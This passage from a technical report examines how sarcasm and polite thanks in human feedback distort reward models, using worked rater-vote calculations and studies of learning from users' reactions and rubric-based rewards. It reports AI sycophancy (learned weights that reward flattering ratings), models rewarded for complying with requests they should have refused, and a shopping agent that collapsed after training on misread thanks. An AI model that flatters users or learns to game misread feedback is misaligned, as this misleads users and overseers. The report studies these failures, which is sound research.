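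None of the three more elaborate methods was clearly better than a simple majority. Swanson and colleagues noticed that Karger's algorithm tended to measure raters' productivity rather than their reliability, giving most weight to the few who had labelled the most. Weighting raters by agreement has a more basic flaw when meaning is implied, because a rater who regularly recognises irony that others miss will often disagree with them and so count for less.

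Adding raters made more difference than using weights. On the ambiguous replies, labels from three raters matched the final ones about 80% of the time, and labels from ten matched almost 90%. The researchers recommend collecting three labels for most texts and up to seven when the first three disagree. But the final labels came from the same pool of 25 raters, so these figures measure how well a smaller group reproduces the pool's answer, not how often that answer is right.

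The two-vote rule did fairly well in the new study. Of 78 replies that exactly two of the original raters had called sarcastic, 44 counted as sarcastic after the new labels, as did 6 of 29 replies with one original vote and 61 of 78 with three. The sample contained unusually many ambiguous replies, so these proportions would not hold for the forum as a whole. One reply, about a student who had killed a suspected burglar with a samurai sword, began, "Oh, if we only had the requisite absolute civilian gun bans". Only two of the first five raters called it sarcastic, but after 25 more labels the methods classified it as sarcastic with certainty.

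This shows that a small panel can overlook sarcasm that most people would recognise. Swanson and colleagues checked the minority's verdicts by collecting more votes, so their result can't show whether a minority is ever right when most people are wrong. If only 30% of people could recognise a remark as sarcastic, a majority of 25 new raters would call it sincere more than 98% of the time, and the minority would look mistaken unless we had an account from the person who made the remark.

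A calculation shows when a minority verdict is worth accepting. Suppose that 30% of raters recognise a certain kind of subtle sarcasm, that 5% see sarcasm in a sincere text, and that seven raters label each text independently. The chance that at least two of them recognise a sarcastic text is

1 − 0.7⁷ − 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ ≈ 67%.

The same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.3 gives a false alarm rate of about 4%. The last column below assumes that 10% of texts are sarcastic.

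| Votes needed out of seven | Sarcastic texts found | Sincere texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 4% | 63% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.4% | 91% |
| 4 (a majority) | 13% | 0.02% | 99% |

A majority vote is almost never wrong when it flags a text as sarcastic, but it misses seven in eight sarcastic texts. The two-vote rule finds five times as many sarcastic texts, but more than a third of the texts it flags are not sarcastic.

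The two-vote rule works well only if false alarms are rare. Going by the *iSarcasm* figures, an individual rater recognised about 64% of the sarcastic tweets and saw sarcasm in about 23% of the sincere ones. With seven independent raters like these, the rule would flag half of all sincere texts, and only 18% of the texts it flagged would be sarcastic. Requiring a majority would catch 78% of the sarcasm and flag only 5% of the sincere texts. A developer therefore has to measure both error rates on texts whose meaning is known before choosing a threshold.

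No vote threshold can recover sarcasm that no rater notices. Suppose the 30% recognition rate is an average over two equal groups of sarcastic texts, one that 60% of raters recognise and one that none do. The two-vote rule would then find nearly all of the first group but flag texts in the second only through false alarms, so it would find about half of the sarcasm instead of two thirds.

Votes are also more useful for finding texts that need a closer look than for deciding the label. With the error rates in the table, a text with exactly two votes has a 46% chance of being sarcastic, so an automatic label would be wrong about half the time. Such texts make up about 7% of the total but contain almost a third of the sarcasm. Suppose a developer accepted three or more votes as sarcasm and asked the people who wrote the two-vote texts what they had meant. If they answered honestly, the labels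 would still find 67% of the sarcasm, and the share of flagged texts that were sarcastic would rise from 63% to 95%. For veiled insults, the developer would have to ask someone who knows the people or the place, since the writer would have good reason to deny the insult.

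## Can training correct for what the labels leave out?

A developer who cannot improve the labels can still change what a model learns from them. Earlier sections covered ways to do this, including counterfactual pairs for reward models, prompts that explain the use-mention distinction, and training on indirect answers. Another approach is to interpret the feedback more carefully. Raters who explain their choices and users who type "thanks a lot" may also mean more than they say, or something different.

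### What teachers leave unsaid

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied how people teach in their own words. In their game, one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth. A second player, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each eight-second round. A shape's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its form determined how many. Among 104 pairs of people, teachers judged what the robot had just done ("Not a good move") in 63% of rounds and described the shapes ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%.

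The researchers then recruited 148 more people and had each of them teach one of three programs.

- The literal learner used a standard tool to score how positive a message sounded. It then worked out what the message was about, such as a colour or the shapes the robot had just collected, and adjusted its estimates of their value to match.
- The pragmatic learner did the same but added two assumptions based on Grice's maxims. If a teacher named something without judging it, as in "pink circles", it assumed the teacher meant they were good. It also lowered its estimates for everything the teacher had not mentioned.
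- The neural learner was a small network trained on the earlier games to predict the values directly from the message and the robot's behaviour.

The table gives average scores as a percentage of the best possible score. The last column comes from a separate test in which the programs learned only from descriptions from many teachers.

| Learner | Taught live | Replayed messages from earlier games | Descriptions only |
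|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Neural | 35.0 | 25.3 | 53.2 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 58.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | not applicable | not applicable |

Across the live and replayed games combined, the pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and the neural one by 11.5 (3.7 to 19.4). The difference between the literal and neural learners could be due to chance. The pragmatic learner came close to the human score even though the human players also saw their points after each round, information the programs didn't receive.

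The two assumptions suit this game especially well because few of the shapes are worth collecting and a teacher has good reason to name them. Sumers and colleagues also tuned how much the program lowered its estimates of unmentioned features. The result shows that what teachers leave out can be informative, but it is not evidence about irony. Both the literal and the pragmatic learner take praise at face value, so a sarcastic "Great job" after a terrible round would raise their estimates of whatever the robot had just collected.

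### Why naming one reason counts against the others

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, apply a similar idea to preference labels. They ask people which of two options is better and which features decided it, and they treat any unnamed feature as irrelevant to that choice. They then create extra training pairs by swapping these features between the options and keeping the original label.

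Suppose a user writes, "Wonderful, you deleted my file again," and a rater compares two replies that differ in three ways.

| Feature | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| How it takes the message | As a complaint | As praise |
| Length | Long | Short |
| Tone | Formal | Friendly |

The rater prefers A. If the reward model adds up a weight for each feature, A's lead over B is

w₁ + w₂ + w₃,

where w₁ is the weight for taking the message as a complaint, w₂ for being long and w₃ for being formal. The label does not show which of these mattered. Training that starts with all three weights at zero will raise them equally, perhaps to 0.5 each. Now suppose the reward model has to compare a short, friendly reply that recognises the complaint with a long, formal one that takes it as praise. The first reply's lead is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the reward model prefers the misreading.

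If the rater adds, "A saw that the user was complaining," the method treats length and tone as irrelevant. Swapping the length, the tone or both gives three more pairs, and the reply that recognises the complaint wins each of them. Its leads in the four pairs are

w₁ + w₂ + w₃, w₁ − w₂ + w₃, w₁ + w₂ − w₃ and w₁ − w₂ − w₃.

Length favours the winner twice and the loser twice, and so does tone. Their weights therefore stay at zero while w₁ grows, and the reward model now gets the new comparison right.

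Peng and colleagues tested their method on choices between mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. In the full version, people chose a mushroom and also said which was better on each feature. In simulations, learning accurate rewards took fewer comparisons with this version than with ordinary preference labels, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. Those who used the full version did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only chose between mushrooms, but with twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

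The participants also had an easier task than raters do, because the researchers told them which features made a mushroom tasty, so nobody could overlook the one that mattered. A rater who misses the user's sarcasm might choose reply A because it is thorough, and name only its length. The method would then treat the rater's silence about how a reply interprets the message as evidence that the interpretation didn't matter, even though the rater never noticed the sarcasm. The swapped pairs would hold w₁ at zero, whereas without the explanation it would at least have risen along with the other weights.

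The researchers acknowledge that swapping features is also harder in text than in a list of mushroom properties. A language model could shorten a reply, but turning an apology into "You're welcome!" changes almost everything else about it.

### When people are not trying to teach

The pragmatic learners above assume that people choose their feedback to be informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if that assumption is wrong. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a person who only wants to reach the goal is equally likely to take either, but someone who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed will walk on it.

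Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is only trying to reach the goal, the probability that grass is forbidden is

1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%.

A robot that assumes the person is teaching will be 100% certain that the grass is off limits, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. The walk itself provides very little evidence for this.

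Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. Let H₀ be a person who simply pursues a goal and H₁ one who adapts their behaviour to teach a literal learner. Let R₀ be the literal learner, which makes the best use of what H₀ does, and R₁ the pragmatic learner, which makes the best use of what H₁ does. If U is how well a pair does together, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last steps hold because each learner is the best response to the person it assumes. The middle step holds because a literal learner does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher.

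They also tested both learners on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid where some tile colours might lose them points. Some acted only for themselves, while others knew that another person would learn from their route. The literal learner did better with both groups, although its lead with the people who were trying to teach was not statistically significant. One reason may be that only 70% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of someone pursuing a goal. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pragmatic learner's accuracy by about ten percentage points and hardly affected the literal learner's. That explains only part of the result, since the pragmatic learner would still have been ahead after such a drop.

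This is a serious objection to assuming that silence is informative, but the theorem does not show that a literal learner is better for a mixed group of people. That depends on how bad each mistake is. If a pragmatic learner scores 8 points higher than a literal one with people who are teaching and 24 points lower with people who are not, it does better on average when teachers make up more than 24 / (8 + 24) = 75% of the group. If the loss is only 8 points, the threshold falls to 50%.

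In the robot game, the gains evidently outweighed the losses, even though Sumers and colleagues kept the data from teachers who misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. This is probably because the teachers used language. A literal learner can learn a good deal from a route across a grid but almost nothing from "pink circles", because the words contain no judgement. The assumption is also safer in Peng and colleagues' method, which asks people directly what decided their choice. The researchers also apply it cautiously, treating an unnamed feature as irrelevant only for the two values being compared and not concluding that the person never cares about it.

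### How sarcastic thanks becomes praise

Developers can also learn from what users type after a reply. These users know what they meant and often whether the reply helped, which removes two of the raters' main disadvantages. But each message still has to be classified as satisfied or not, and several systems do this with methods that would easily misread sarcasm.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) calculates a reward from emotional keywords in the user's next message and from whether the message stays on topic. The sarcastic reply "Wonderful, you deleted my file again" is on topic. If "wonderful" is on the list of positive keywords, the deletion earns a reward, and the system becomes more likely to use the same stored information about the user next time.

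Thanks are an especially common cue. *WildFeedback* (2024) lists gratitude among its signs of satisfaction. When GPT-4 marked a user there as satisfied, it was right about 73% of the time. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) also treats thanks as a sign that the previous reply was satisfactory. Its manual reviews agreed with a language model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases, but the reviewers relied on the same kind of vocabulary, so they could have shared the model's mistakes.

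In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), the strongest reason for classifying one user as satisfied is the user's "Thank you". The assistant had just said that the requested dates were unavailable, and the user had declined its offer to check others. The user may have been content with the assistant's effort, but the "Thank you" looks more like a polite way to end a failed booking.

A transcript can also lose the only clue to sarcasm. To test voice assistants, *ParaS2S* (2025) had a language model write requests that read as cheerful but could be sarcastic when spoken, such as "Wow, you're really on top of things today!" A system that learns from transcripts could not tell the cheerful version from the sarcastic one.

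Mistaking even a few sarcastic complaints for praise could matter, because users seldom praise an assistant. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify messages from over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It labelled only 1.25% of messages as positive feedback, while in 26.5% it found users retrying a request with some correction or clarification. Suppose that for every hundred of these corrections it recognised, GPT-4o also mistook one sarcastic complaint for praise. Those complaints would make up about 0.27% of all messages and more than a fifth of the messages labelled as praise.

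One of Jin and colleagues' methods largely avoids this danger by learning from users' corrections. A model rewrites the unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message, and training favours the rewrite over the original. If the classifier mistakes a sarcastic complaint for praise, the system misses a chance to learn but does not reward the bad reply. Models trained this way improved on several tests, though the researchers found they had to filter out low-quality data first.

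Detecting feedback is difficult even without sarcasm. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), two of the researchers labelled messages in the same conversations as positive, negative or no feedback, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.74. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Sincere praise can be a bad guide too, as Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training models to repeat praised replies and avoid criticised ones had mixed results. One model's score on a benchmark of difficult user questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on one set of conversations and to 24.3 with another. Training this model on better replies, written using the content of users' complaints, helped it on short questions but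 hurt it on the difficult ones.

### What happens when a model learns from polite thanks

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured how often a system misreads users' reactions and how those mistakes affect a model that learns from them. Each day the model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, bought products for simulated users in an online shop. Each night it trained on the purchases that a second small model had judged successful by reading the users' reactions, without seeing what had been bought.

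This second model had learned from labels written by a much larger one, Qwen3-32B. When Kongsilp had the larger model label reactions it had written itself, it mistook about half of the sarcastic ones for approval, along with about half of the politely unhappy ones and 16% of those that warmly thanked the assistant for trying. Some of the sarcastic reactions may have been poorly written, since nobody checked whether people would recognise the sarcasm. But the larger model had written them to be sarcastic and still misread many of them, which suggests that a model can produce sarcasm without reliably recognising it.

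The simulated shoppers were not sarcastic, so the experiment shows the effect of polite thanks. After the assistant failed to buy anything, one shopper wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this the highest possible score, and the failed attempt became training data. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night and almost entirely stopped buying things. It never recovered, because it then had only failures to learn from.

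Kongsilp then built a component that reads reactions and first checks whether each one clearly judges the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for trying do not, so the system learns nothing from them.

| | Earlier reader | Reader that first asks for a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Give-ups and polite complaints taken as success | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Plain acceptances recognised | 70% | 59% |
| Runs that collapsed | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

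The first row probably overstates the improvement, because the instructions for labelling the new reader's training data included an example almost identical to the shopper's message above. The caution also left the four surviving runs with only about two purchases a day to learn from, compared with about 20 for a model trained on the true outcomes. The runs stayed close to that model for two weeks, but by day 60 their scores had fallen from between 53 and 60 out of 100 to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp does not know whether the shortage of purchases caused the decline.

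In a second setting, the model handled customer service, and customers could not see whether it had changed their booking. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. The reader understood these customers correctly, but they were wrong about whether their booking had been changed. The user with the deleted file can judge the result more reliably, because a missing file is easy to notice.

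Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do next as well as from what they say. A user who writes "Wonderful" and then restores the file from a backup has shown that the message was a complaint. This evidence may come late or never, but unlike thanks, it is rarely just politeness.

### Scoring one behaviour at a time

An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, which makes it hard to see whether it has learned to favour literal replies. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, split the score into parts. They had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 criteria, such as whether a reply overstates its certainty, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum:

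r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + β₂φ₂(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y),

where φᵢ is the score of reply y to message x on criterion i, and βᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted which replies a model preferred after reading the constitution. They then selected the reply with the highest reward for each prompt and trained the model to imitate it. The model being trained also did the scoring and the ranking.

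A rubric can protect against biased labels in two ways. If one of its criteria covers the unwanted behaviour, a developer can see that the labels reward that behaviour and change the criterion's weight. The reward model also has little means of learning a bias that depends on something no criterion records.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the first defence on sycophancy. Each model rated the same poem, mathematical solution or argument from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A model that judges only the text would give the same rating both times. The weights fitted to the preferences of Gemma, one of the three models tested, rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. Replacing that reward with a penalty made all three models' ratings depend much less on the user's opinion, even for arguments, which the training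 had left out. Some of the effect remained, partly because the scorer sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two replies the lower sycophancy score.

The test of the second defence used preference labels altered to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the language models trained with them, whereas rubric-based ones passed on very little. The rubric recorded whether a reply treated men and women differently, but not which it favoured, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

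### A criterion for what the user meant

A developer could add "answers what the user meant" to the scoring criteria. If most raters had taken sarcastic complaints literally, the weight fitted to their labels would probably be too low, or even negative, but the developer could raise it without collecting new labels. The criterion would also make the scorer consider the user's meaning every time. This could matter a great deal for a model that can explain sarcasm when asked but does not act on it unprompted, because training on its own scores would then teach it to use an ability it already has.

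Omitting the criterion would be a poor defence against raters who missed the sarcasm, because the reward model would have just as much trouble learning from those who recognised it.

The scorer has to work out for itself whether the user is being ironic, because the criterion does not include what the user meant. If the scorer takes "Wonderful, you deleted my file again" as praise, it will give "You're welcome!" full marks and the apology none. Suppose the criterion is worth one point of reward and the scorer recognises 70% of sarcastic complaints. The next table shows the apology's lead over "You're welcome!", starting from the reward gaps calculated earlier for two groups of raters.

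| Labels that follow the literal reading | Lead without the criterion | Lead if the scorer recognises the sarcasm | Lead if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.41 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 1.85 | −0.15 |

In the first row, the criterion corrects the reward for seven complaints in ten and makes it worse for the other three. In the second, the reward model had already learned from the raters to score the apology higher, and the criterion reverses that ranking for three complaints in ten. Raising the weight further would amplify the scorer's mistakes along with its correct readings.

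Breaking the judgement into smaller questions may not help. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a sarcasm detector that separately assesses a remark's literal meaning, what people would normally expect, and the speaker's intention. It missed the sarcasm in "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." The detector rated the literal meaning as positive and praise as socially appropriate, and it found little sign of sarcastic intent, so all three assessments pointed to sincere praise. A rubric with several criteria for implied meaning could fail the same way if one model scored them all.

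A developer could adapt Gaebler and colleagues' method for scoring sycophancy. Their scorer removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new reply from the model, and checks whether the model's judgement has changed. For irony, the scorer could put the user's message in a sincere context and an ironic one, as in the test suggested earlier for reward models, and get a reply to each. A model that answers "You're welcome!" in both is ignoring the context. This comparison doesn't require knowing whether the original message was sarcastic, but deciding which reply the original user should get does. The scorer therefore needs the same check as human raters, on messages whose writers have confirmed what they meant.
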